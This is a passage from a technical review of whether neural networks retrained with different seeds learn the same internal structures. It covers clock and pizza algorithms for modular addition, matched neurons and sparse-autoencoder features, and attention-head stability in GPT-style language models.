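Jeong and colleagues' results look more uniform than those from Chughtai and colleagues' 50 seeds, partly because the two studies count differently. Jeong and colleagues asked which of two candidates won, while Chughtai and colleagues listed every representation whose correlation with the outputs exceeded 0.005. In eight of Jeong and colleagues' 20 runs, between 42% and 67% of the final embedding lay outside the predicted subspace and could include other representations.

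### Clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues found a second way to do modular addition. They fixed the attention in a transformer so that it weighted both numbers equally. Such a network can easily add the two points on the circle but can't easily multiply their coordinates, so it takes their midpoint instead. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza algorithm.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Every other pair that sums to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Doubling 15° gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the right answer. ReLU units can approximately double the angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

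Midpoints near the centre give a weak signal. The pairs 0 and 6 and 1 and 7 both have their midpoint exactly at the centre, even though their sums differ. With w = 360° × k/n, the score for a candidate answer c is:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. A network can compensate by using several versions of the pizza algorithm that score low on different pairs of inputs.

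In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the hidden layer's outputs for every input, which doesn't explain how the layer does the doubling.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from fixed to fully learned in transformers of many widths, all trained on addition mod 59. Strong attention mostly produced the "clock" algorithm and weak attention the "pizza" algorithm, with a sharp change between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce clocks. The choice of algorithm therefore depends heavily on the architecture. The seed may matter as well, since they got a pizza after several tries with fully learned attention and a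 width of 1,024.

Even the circles were less universal than the earlier work suggests. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings. The test is strict, and a network with two circles of similar size can fail it because the circles blend together in the analysis. But some embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these networks.

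### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures on addition mod 59, including transformers with fixed and with learned attention. For each neuron, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most. In a pizza, a and b should be close together on the circle, so that their midpoint is far from the centre. This was usually the case in both types of transformer, and their distributions of pairs were only 0.03 apart on a scale where 0 means identical. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together were 0.17 to 0.29 away from the others.

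In a reanalysis of the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the first-layer activity formed a filled disc, as expected of a pizza network, instead of the ring expected of a clock. This is strong evidence against the original account of that network, because both analyses used the same trained network and a difference in training can't explain the result.

McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm even more abstractly, by analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to one coset, and only 10 is in both. Similarly, a neuron with frequency k responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, which they call an approximate coset, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer. They compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first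 search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer writes it with a queue or a linked list.

Networks without attention kept 100% accuracy when their neurons were replaced with fitted sine waves, which supports describing the neurons as sine waves. This held over a wide range of settings and for networks with up to four layers. In transformers, the description needed an extra term after the first layer.

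The finer distinction also has some support, including in the appendix to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' paper. They tested the two measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to tell clocks from pizzas. Neither measure classified every network correctly, but the two types of transformer differed by 0.78 on one of them, a difference labeled very strong in the appendix's table. The two types can therefore share a first-layer shape and still respond differently to changes in their inputs.

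| Level of description | Retrained copies | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies or representations | Vary, although S5 networks have strong preferences | Their number varies greatly |
| Clock or pizza | Mostly the same, with exceptions | Disputed |
| Approximate cosets | The same | The same in the networks tested |

Two runs can therefore match at one level of description and differ at another, so the rows of the table can all be true at once. A finer level is worth keeping if it predicts something that a coarser one does not. For example, when Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles in each embedding, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the clock network's stayed at 100%. With one circle left, the pizza network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as its formula predicts. The approximate-coset description does not predict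 this failure. The comparison covers only one network of each type, so the next step is to repeat it on the 703 networks.

A coarser level of description is more useful if it predicts what will be found in networks that nobody has trained yet, as the logarithmic formula does. Researchers should also be able to say what evidence would count against it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with side-by-side embeddings form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) rather than a disc. They still count this as universality, because the disc is a flattened torus. This is mathematically correct, but the universality claim becomes harder to refute each time its supporters allow another shape.

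Agreement between seeds is evidence only if the seeds could have disagreed. Jeong and colleagues trained ten networks on S5, the group of all rearrangements of five items, after removing the information needed to tell most rearrangements apart. All ten got exactly 149 of 8,640 test questions right, because the restriction forced them to give many answers identical scores, so the choice of test questions alone determined how many they got right.

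### Matching brackets in another layer

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a task closer to language. Their transformers read sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), and predict which type of bracket closes next. The main version of the task has 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. Each transformer has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one attention head per layer.

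In the main network, the layer-1 head attends almost entirely to the opening bracket that needs closing. Sharma and colleagues blocked that one connection in four networks trained on harder versions of the task. This lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

They then trained more seeds on the main task. Several gave the same result, but one reached similar accuracy with its specialised attention in layer 0. In Trott's terms, the circuits correspond in function but not in position. A researcher who tested only the layer-1 connection in that run could have concluded the circuit was missing.

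They saw a similar result in four networks trained to match a verb to its subject in simple template sentences. All four reached at least 99.2% accuracy. Blocking the layer-1 connection from subject to verb reduced three to chance. The fourth carried part of the information through layer 0 and failed only when they blocked both layers. Four runs are too few to tell how common such exceptions are.

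One of their replication results is weak evidence. Copying the layer-1 attention output from a clean run into a corrupted one restored the correct answer perfectly in every seed, but they acknowledge that the architecture guarantees this, because nothing after that point brings in information from other positions.

### From toy tasks to language models

Failures of universality in these networks are better evidence about language models than successes are. If copies trained on modular addition learn different frequencies, strong universality can't hold in general. But agreement between copies on modular addition is only weak evidence that networks trained on text would agree too.

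The amount of variation between seeds in these small networks may also differ from that in language models. Networks trained on modular addition learn such varied frequencies because the numbers are interchangeable. Most words aren't, so language models may learn more similar features from different seeds. But they also have many more layers and heads that could do the same job, so its location may be less predictable.

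The methods are also hard to transfer. Modular addition with n = 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, and mathematicians have studied its structure for centuries. Stander and colleagues had the same advantages and still found the work difficult. The subspace that Jeong and colleagues calculate is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. Even on group tasks, it is no more informative than a random subspace once the inputs pass through an ordinary encoder.

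## Neurons and sparse features matched across retrained networks

Nobody knows in advance which features a network should learn from photographs or ordinary text, so researchers compare retrained copies by looking for units that respond similarly to the same inputs.

### Image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet, a network from 2012. The copies started from different random weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues found each unit's best match in the same layer of another copy, using correlations over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection.

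Some units had a counterpart with a correlation close to 1, while the worst-matched units reached only about 0.3. In the first of the five convolutional layers, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Bali and colleagues later found that attention heads in transformers also match less closely in the middle layers.

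A unit that matches no single unit in the other copy may still match a mixture of several. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other copy's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A reasonable prediction took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units cover the same subspace in both copies, but each copy divides it among its units differently. For example, one copy might represent faces with six units and another with five, in which case one-to-one matching would pair the sixth with an unrelated unit.

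In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues didn't know why. Their evidence for shared subspaces therefore comes mainly from the first two layers.

Three years later, Wang, Hu and colleagues found very low similarity in convolutional layers, which seems to contradict this. They tested five copies each of several deeper image networks. In accurate networks, the layers near the output did match as a whole, which they attributed to the copies having to give the same answers. Even in those layers, they found very few small groups of matching neurons.

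Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly each study defines a match. Wang and colleagues start with all the units in both layers and repeatedly delete any unit that the remaining units in the other layer can't reproduce within a set tolerance. Suppose a unit in copy A is exactly the sum of two unrelated, equally strong units in copy B, and nothing else in A resembles either of them. Li and colleagues' methods would find that the unit in A has a correlation of 0.71 with its best match in B, and that B's two units together predict it perfectly. Wang and colleagues' method would delete both of B's units because A can't reproduce either one separately. It would then delete the unit in A because B no longer has the units needed to reproduce it, leaving an empty match.

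The method is also strict about single pairs, since a tolerance of 0.3 requires a correlation of about 0.95, far above the 0.5 that Li and colleagues used to count unmatched units. The findings conflict less than the conclusions suggest, because Li and colleagues also found few good single matches in the later layers. Wang and colleagues asked whether their networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was the wrong measure. Kornblith and colleagues' CKA results suggest that the measure was wrong, at least for overall geometry.

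Even the overall geometry of a network's responses varies between copies. Mehrer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared networks by the distances between their responses to different images. Copies that differed only in their seed differed significantly in these distances, about as much as networks trained on images with different statistics. This held for several architectures, training sets and distance measures. Most of the variation was in how individual images were arranged, rather than where the centre of each category lay. Dropout made the copies more consistent but didn't remove the differences. Consistency also fell as accuracy rose during training, so the differences weren't just left over from the starting weights.

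The earlier layers were much more consistent than the later ones. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* cites Mehrer and colleagues' finding that consistency in the third layer of AlexNet was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the third layer of Li and colleagues' similar network, most units had no counterpart scoring above 0.5. The networks weren't identical, but we would expect this contrast if retrained copies arrange images in much the same way while using different units to do it.

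### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, extended this kind of comparison to language models, using open replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, each trained with five seeds. The neurons they compared are the hidden units in the feed-forward part of each transformer layer. For every neuron in one run, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four runs over 100 million tokens, then averaged the four correlations.

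To account for chance matches, the search was repeated after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other runs with a random matrix. This keeps most of the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons. The excess correlation is the original score minus the score from this second search. It measures how much better a neuron matches an actual neuron in another run than it matches a random mixture of neurons from that run.

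Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one run of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers and the same residual stream width, so size can't be the whole explanation.

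The paper acknowledges that no principle determines the threshold. The threshold is also strict, since a neuron with an average correlation of 0.8 would fail if its baseline were 0.35. The result shows that few neurons clearly recur as individuals, but it gives little evidence about how much information the runs share. The neurons that did recur usually did so in every run. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the correlations in the best-matching and worst-matching runs differed by only 0.105 on average.

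Most universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a particular word or word fragment. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly.

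Neurons also affect the output in similar ways at similar depths across runs. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, neurons that make a particular set of next tokens more likely become common after halfway through the layers. Near the end, neurons that make particular tokens less likely largely replace them. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in five sizes of Pythia. A researcher could therefore predict roughly where such neurons will be in a new run, but usually couldn't find a given neuron's counterpart.

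A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracks five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appear early, and over 80% remain universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increases the loss, but they also tend to have large weights, so the fairest comparison is with removing other neurons whose weights are just as large.

### Retraining the dictionary

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers study SAE features instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the analysis seed, which here sets the SAE's starting weights. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same Pythia-160M model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features and used TopK, which keeps the k most active features for each token and sets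 the rest to zero.

Paulo and Belrose matched the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

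Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell with a larger dictionary or a larger k and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation. This helps explain why earlier work with smaller ReLU dictionaries found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, and why Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, described their training as robust after comparing two seeds.

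A convincing description of a feature is poor evidence that the feature will recur. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated this description as accurate. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Very few of the features recurred across analysis seeds, yet automated descriptions of them could score well.

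Agreement between two SAEs can also be misleading if they start from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed. This makes it more plausible that a shared seed also explains the closely matching decoders in McCann's experiments.

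The seed used to train an SAE may have a very large effect on which features match. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs trained with different seeds on the same language model. When the language model was lightly pruned (some of its weights were set to zero), 50% to 80% of SAE features still matched those from the original model. These comparisons used seed 0 as the reference. If the SAEs for the pruned models also started from seed 0, the shared starting weights could explain much of the agreement, and changing the SAE seed would have disrupted the features far more than pruning the language model did.

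*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller token counts. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the same features.

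Even these figures may be higher than independent seeds would give. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues use as examples have the same index number in both SAEs. With many thousands of features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights.

### Separating the analysis seed from the training seed

All these SAE comparisons don't show how much features change when the language model itself is retrained. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) varied both the SAE seed and the language model's seed. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and compared the features with those from three other sets of SAEs: one trained on the same Pythia, one on a Pythia with a different training seed, and one on Mamba, a language model of similar size that doesn't use attention. For each feature, they took the highest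 correlation, over a million tokens, with any feature in the other set.

| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE training only | 0.81 |
| SAE training and the language model's training seed | 0.76 |
| SAE training, language-model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score appears even without retraining the language model. A new training seed lowers the average score by another 0.05, and a new architecture lowers it by a further 0.02. For over 60% of the features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the retrained Pythia.

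These figures are the most direct evidence so far of how much the seed and the architecture each contribute, but they are rough. With only one retrained Pythia, we can't tell whether a gap of 0.02 is larger than the ordinary difference between two runs. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search covered twice as many candidates, which raises the best match slightly. Differences between average correlations aren't variance components, so we can't read them as percentages of the total variation.

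The design is still the right one to copy because it includes a second SAE trained on the first run, which shows how much disagreement to expect from the SAEs alone. If a researcher trains only one SAE on each of two runs and finds that half the features match, the other half could differ because of the language models or the SAEs.

### Can better methods make features recur?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that pessimism about SAEs is premature because the right method can make them much more consistent. They measure consistency by matching the features of two SAEs one to one and averaging the cosine similarities of the matched decoder directions. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80.

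Song and colleagues' average similarity of 0.80 conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it seems to. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that made each type of SAE most consistent, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical user would get.

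The paper supports its argument with a theorem about sparse sums. Suppose each activation is a sum of at most k features, and two different sums never give the same result. With enough suitable data, any two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly under these conditions must contain the same features, apart from their order and scale. In simulated data with 16 true features, TopK SAEs of the same size recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs.

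With real language models, nobody knows how many true features there are or whether the theorem's assumptions hold. Even in simulations, consistency drops when the dictionary size doesn't match the number of true features. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones, the SAEs recovered the true features well (0.95) but were less consistent with each other (0.77), because each could use its spare features differently. With 80 features for 800 true ones, consistency fell to 0.60.

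Song and colleagues found TopK to be among the most consistent types, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than ReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues' later experiments side with Paulo and Belrose. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then compared several types of SAE on the same layer:

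| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, was more stable than TopK at the same explained variance. ReLU was also more stable than TopK at nearly the same explained variance, but it needed almost three times as many active features. This ranking held when Gerasimov and colleagues changed the similarity threshold. Song and colleagues used a different language model and tuned each SAE type for consistency. Their standard SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly. The ranking may therefore depend on tuning, but TopK doesn't guarantee consistency.

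Song and colleagues' broader claim has held up better. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often, and used them to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as usual and consisted mostly of stable features. Extra training alone was less effective, leaving about 8% of features in the main setting unstable after 10 billion tokens.

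The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and treat an SAE's features as one valid decomposition rather than the true one. Both recommendations are sensible, although stability across analysis seeds concerns only one training run of the language model.

### Common features and shared subspaces

Common features and subspaces recur more reliably than rare features and single units, although much of the evidence comes from analysis seeds. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, features that activated fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.514 to their matches, compared with 0.964 for the most common features, which activated more than 26,700 times per million. Paulo and Belrose found the same general trend, but some of their unshared features were quite common.

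Song and colleagues' simulations suggest a reason. When some groups of true features were more common than others and the dictionary was too small for all of them, a group's share of the dictionary was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power of 1.4. A group twice as common therefore got about 2.6 times as many features. The few places left could not hold all the rare features, and different SAEs learned different ones.

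In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely they activate, still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. This is reassuring for explaining a model's average behaviour, but less so for finding rare, dangerous behaviour, because a feature with little effect on average can still matter in the few cases where it activates.

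The studies disagree about whether simple features recur most reliably. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' comparisons, the closest matches were mostly features for single tokens, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, while features with more complex meanings typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were more often tied to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words, while stable features more often represented phrases or broader meanings.

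The difference may come from what each study measured. Two features for the same theme can respond with different strength to different examples, which lowers the correlation of their activations even if their directions are similar. It may also come from what each study changed. Gerasimov and colleagues changed only the SAE, and Wang, Ge and colleagues' pattern was weaker when they did the same than when they changed the language model.

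Unstable features may be different descriptions of the same underlying structure. Suppose a language model represents twenty related concepts in a single plane of its activation space. An SAE could cover that plane with many different sets of directions, so two SAEs might find the same plane but share no features. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data like this, with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

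In GPT-2, they found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. But these subspaces had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and even a random subspace of that size would contain around 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so some of the overlap is expected by chance. The SAEs were also all trained on the same network, so any subspace they share could come from that network.

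Li and colleagues' evidence comes from retrained networks, but only from the early layers of an image classifier. To test whether the subspaces of unstable features survive when a language model is retrained, researchers would need to train several SAEs on each of several training runs and align the runs' residual streams before comparing them.

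## Attention heads in retrained language models

Attention heads are easier to compare across training runs than neurons or directions in the residual stream. A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table of the attention weights from each token to itself and the tokens before it. The tokens are the same in every run, so researchers can compare two patterns entry by entry without first aligning the networks' axes.

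### Matching heads across 1,210 runs

In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bali and colleagues trained 26 configurations of GPT-style language models. Twenty-four cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), feed-forward layers (with or without) and optimiser (Adam or AdamW). They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two are GPT-2 small with Adam and with AdamW, each trained five times on 9 billion tokens.

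Their stability score is the average best match described earlier, computed over 100 prompts for the heads of one run, the anchor. For anchor head i, it is

Sᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ [ (1/P) Σₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Bₙⱼ(p)) ]

where N is the number of runs, P is the number of prompts, Aᵢ(p) is the anchor head's pattern on prompt p, and Bₙⱼ(p) is the pattern of head j in run n. If a head's best matches in two other runs score 0.8 and 0.9, its stability is 0.85.

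In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. When Bali and colleagues searched all layers for each head's best match, most matches were still at the same depth, but the best match for a head in the middle layers was often in a neighbouring layer.

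The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Some widening would occur even if layers differed only by chance, because the highest and lowest of eight numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 2.5 times as large with eight layers as with two. But the lowest score wouldn't keep falling near the middle by chance, so the dip there is better evidence of real differences between layers than the size of the gap is. GPT-2 small also differs from the other models in its width, tokeniser and training data, so the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models give the cleanest comparison of depths.

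### What a high score can mean

Two heads can score highly without doing the same job. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this standard, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, were sinks. They also found sinks in Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million parameters.

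Suppose two heads each put 70% of their attention on the first token and the other 30% on a single later token, but never on the same one. Their cosine similarity on a long prompt is still about 0.84, and it rises to 0.94 if the first token gets 80%. Bali and colleagues' published settings add the same start token to every prompt by default, which would give all the heads a common place to put unused attention.

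Some of these heads may do very little. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average. Removing them in specific contexts kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, within 1% of the original. A match between two inactive heads therefore shows only that both runs have surplus heads.

The score also depends on how much the heads within a layer resemble each other. If all eight heads in a layer had nearly the same pattern, any head would match any other well, and the layer would score close to 1 whatever the individual heads did. Bali and colleagues found that heads within early and late layers are much more alike than heads within middle layers. They present this as a separate finding, but it could explain part of the dip in stability in the middle layers. It explains less well why the best matches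 for middle-layer heads are in neighbouring layers, which suggests that some of the dip is real.

The gap between layers was slightly wider in models with 8 heads per layer than in models with 16. This may be because the best chance match improves when there are more heads to choose from. Bali and colleagues report no chance baseline, such as the score against untrained copies, so it is unclear how far 0.70 is above what unrelated heads would score.

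Each configuration's layer scores come from 49 comparisons with the same anchor run, so if that run's layer 5 is unusual, all 49 scores fall together. The dip appears in several configurations with different anchors, so one odd run can't have caused it. But a value such as 0.70 could be too high or too low for a typical run. The weights of all the runs are public, so anyone could use each run as the anchor in turn and report the spread.

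### Weight decay changes the score

AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Bali and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 with AdamW and none with Adam, so for the 24 smaller configurations, comparing the two optimizers is effectively a test of weight decay. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in the 8-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, but only a little in the 2- and 4-layer models that had them. It also rose in GPT-2 small. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, typically changed little.

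This result shows that the training recipe is a third source of variation, alongside the seed and the architecture. The same 8-layer architecture has different stability scores with and without weight decay. If two published models differ in both architecture and recipe, comparing them can't show that the architecture caused the difference in their heads.

Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by stopping weights from growing too large. In their models, layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to have less stable heads. They report this correlation for each configuration, but the eight values for 2-layer models are uninformative because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The other 18 are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues also found that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs.

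Smaller weights could raise the score without making the heads any more alike in which tokens they attend to most. Suppose one head gives three tokens the raw scores (2, 0, 0) and another gives them (0, 2, 0). After the softmax, which turns raw scores into shares of attention, the two patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.28. Halving the query weights halves the raw scores, and the similarity rises to 0.69. Each head still attends most to the same token, but its attention is spread more evenly, so the two patterns overlap more.

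Attention sinks offer another explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters under many different settings. Both they and Gu and colleagues found more sinks with a weight decay of 0.1 than with none:

| Change in training | Source | Sinks before | Sinks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1, 60M parameters | Gu and colleagues | 15.2% | 18.2% |
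| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1, 7B parameters | Sun and colleagues | 33.8% | 46.0% |
| Learning rate doubled to 0.00015, 7B parameters | Sun and colleagues | 18.6% | 31.8% |

For GPT-2 small, Bali and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so the change of optimizer and the higher learning rate could both have increased the number of sinks. The smaller configurations used the same learning rate with both optimizers. The model closest to them in size, Gu and colleagues' 60M model, gained only three percentage points, so sinks are unlikely to account for the whole improvement in those configurations. Neither study of sinks compared seeds, so the link between sinks and stability is a hypothesis.

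This would be easy to test. Researchers could delete the first token's column from each attention pattern, rescale the rest, and recompute the scores. To check the effect of softer attention, they could compare each best match with the similarity between unrelated heads in the same two runs. If AdamW still gave higher scores after both corrections, it would be much clearer that weight decay makes training settle on the same heads.

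### Heads compared with the residual stream

Bali and colleagues also conclude that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it. If so, interpretability researchers could look for recurring structure in the stream even where individual heads vary. However, Bali and colleagues scored heads by cosine similarity and the stream by CKA, which measures whether the same inputs are close together in both networks. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 can't be compared directly. As the earlier example of a rotated layer showed, the same pair of networks can score 0.71 by matching units and 1 by CKA.

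Another difference is that the head score matches each head to a single counterpart, while CKA compares whole layers and ignores how computation is divided within them. The residual stream also carries forward information about the input tokens, which are identical in both runs, so some agreement is guaranteed. To make the scores more comparable, researchers could also apply CKA to the combined output of each layer's heads and report both results alongside scores for untrained networks.

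The conclusion may still be correct. Retrained image networks often represent similar information with different units, and retrained language models could likewise divide the same work differently among their attention heads. But the present evidence doesn't show how much more stable the residual stream is than the heads.

Bali and colleagues removed each head in the anchor run and measured how much perplexity rose. In later layers, removing less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more. If this holds up, the components that matter most to a model could be the ones researchers are least likely to find again in a retrained copy.

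The evidence for this is weak. The correlations within layers were small and noisy, and with eight heads per layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. Inactive heads could produce the same pattern. A head that sends nearly all its attention to the first token is easy to match and makes little difference when removed, so a layer with several such heads would show a negative correlation between stability and importance even if its active heads were equally stable.

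### When heads form and where

Trott followed only previous-token heads, across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he used ten English stories to measure each head's average share of attention from a token to the one before it. He then recorded the highest value in each network.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Its onset was expected between steps 512 and 2,000. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 runs. The average correlation between two runs' trajectories was 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. In larger models, the attention appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

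Any two curves that start low and end high will correlate somewhat. But if two runs made the same abrupt jump one measurement apart, near the point where these heads appear, their correlation over 16 measurements would be only about 0.86. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore strong evidence of similar timing. The study took its early measurements at steps 128, 256, 512 and so on, so it could still miss a difference in onset of nearly a factor of two between seeds.

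The location of these heads was less consistent. In the 14M model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The four sizes showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but positions varied considerably.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. They used sentences in which an adjective settles the meaning of a noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each head, they measured how much attention the noun gave to the adjective. They also tested how well the distance between the model's two representations of "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how closely the two meanings are related.

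They repeated this at 154 points in training for all nine seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, performance changed sharply at similar points, and the largest changes in attention to the adjective came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

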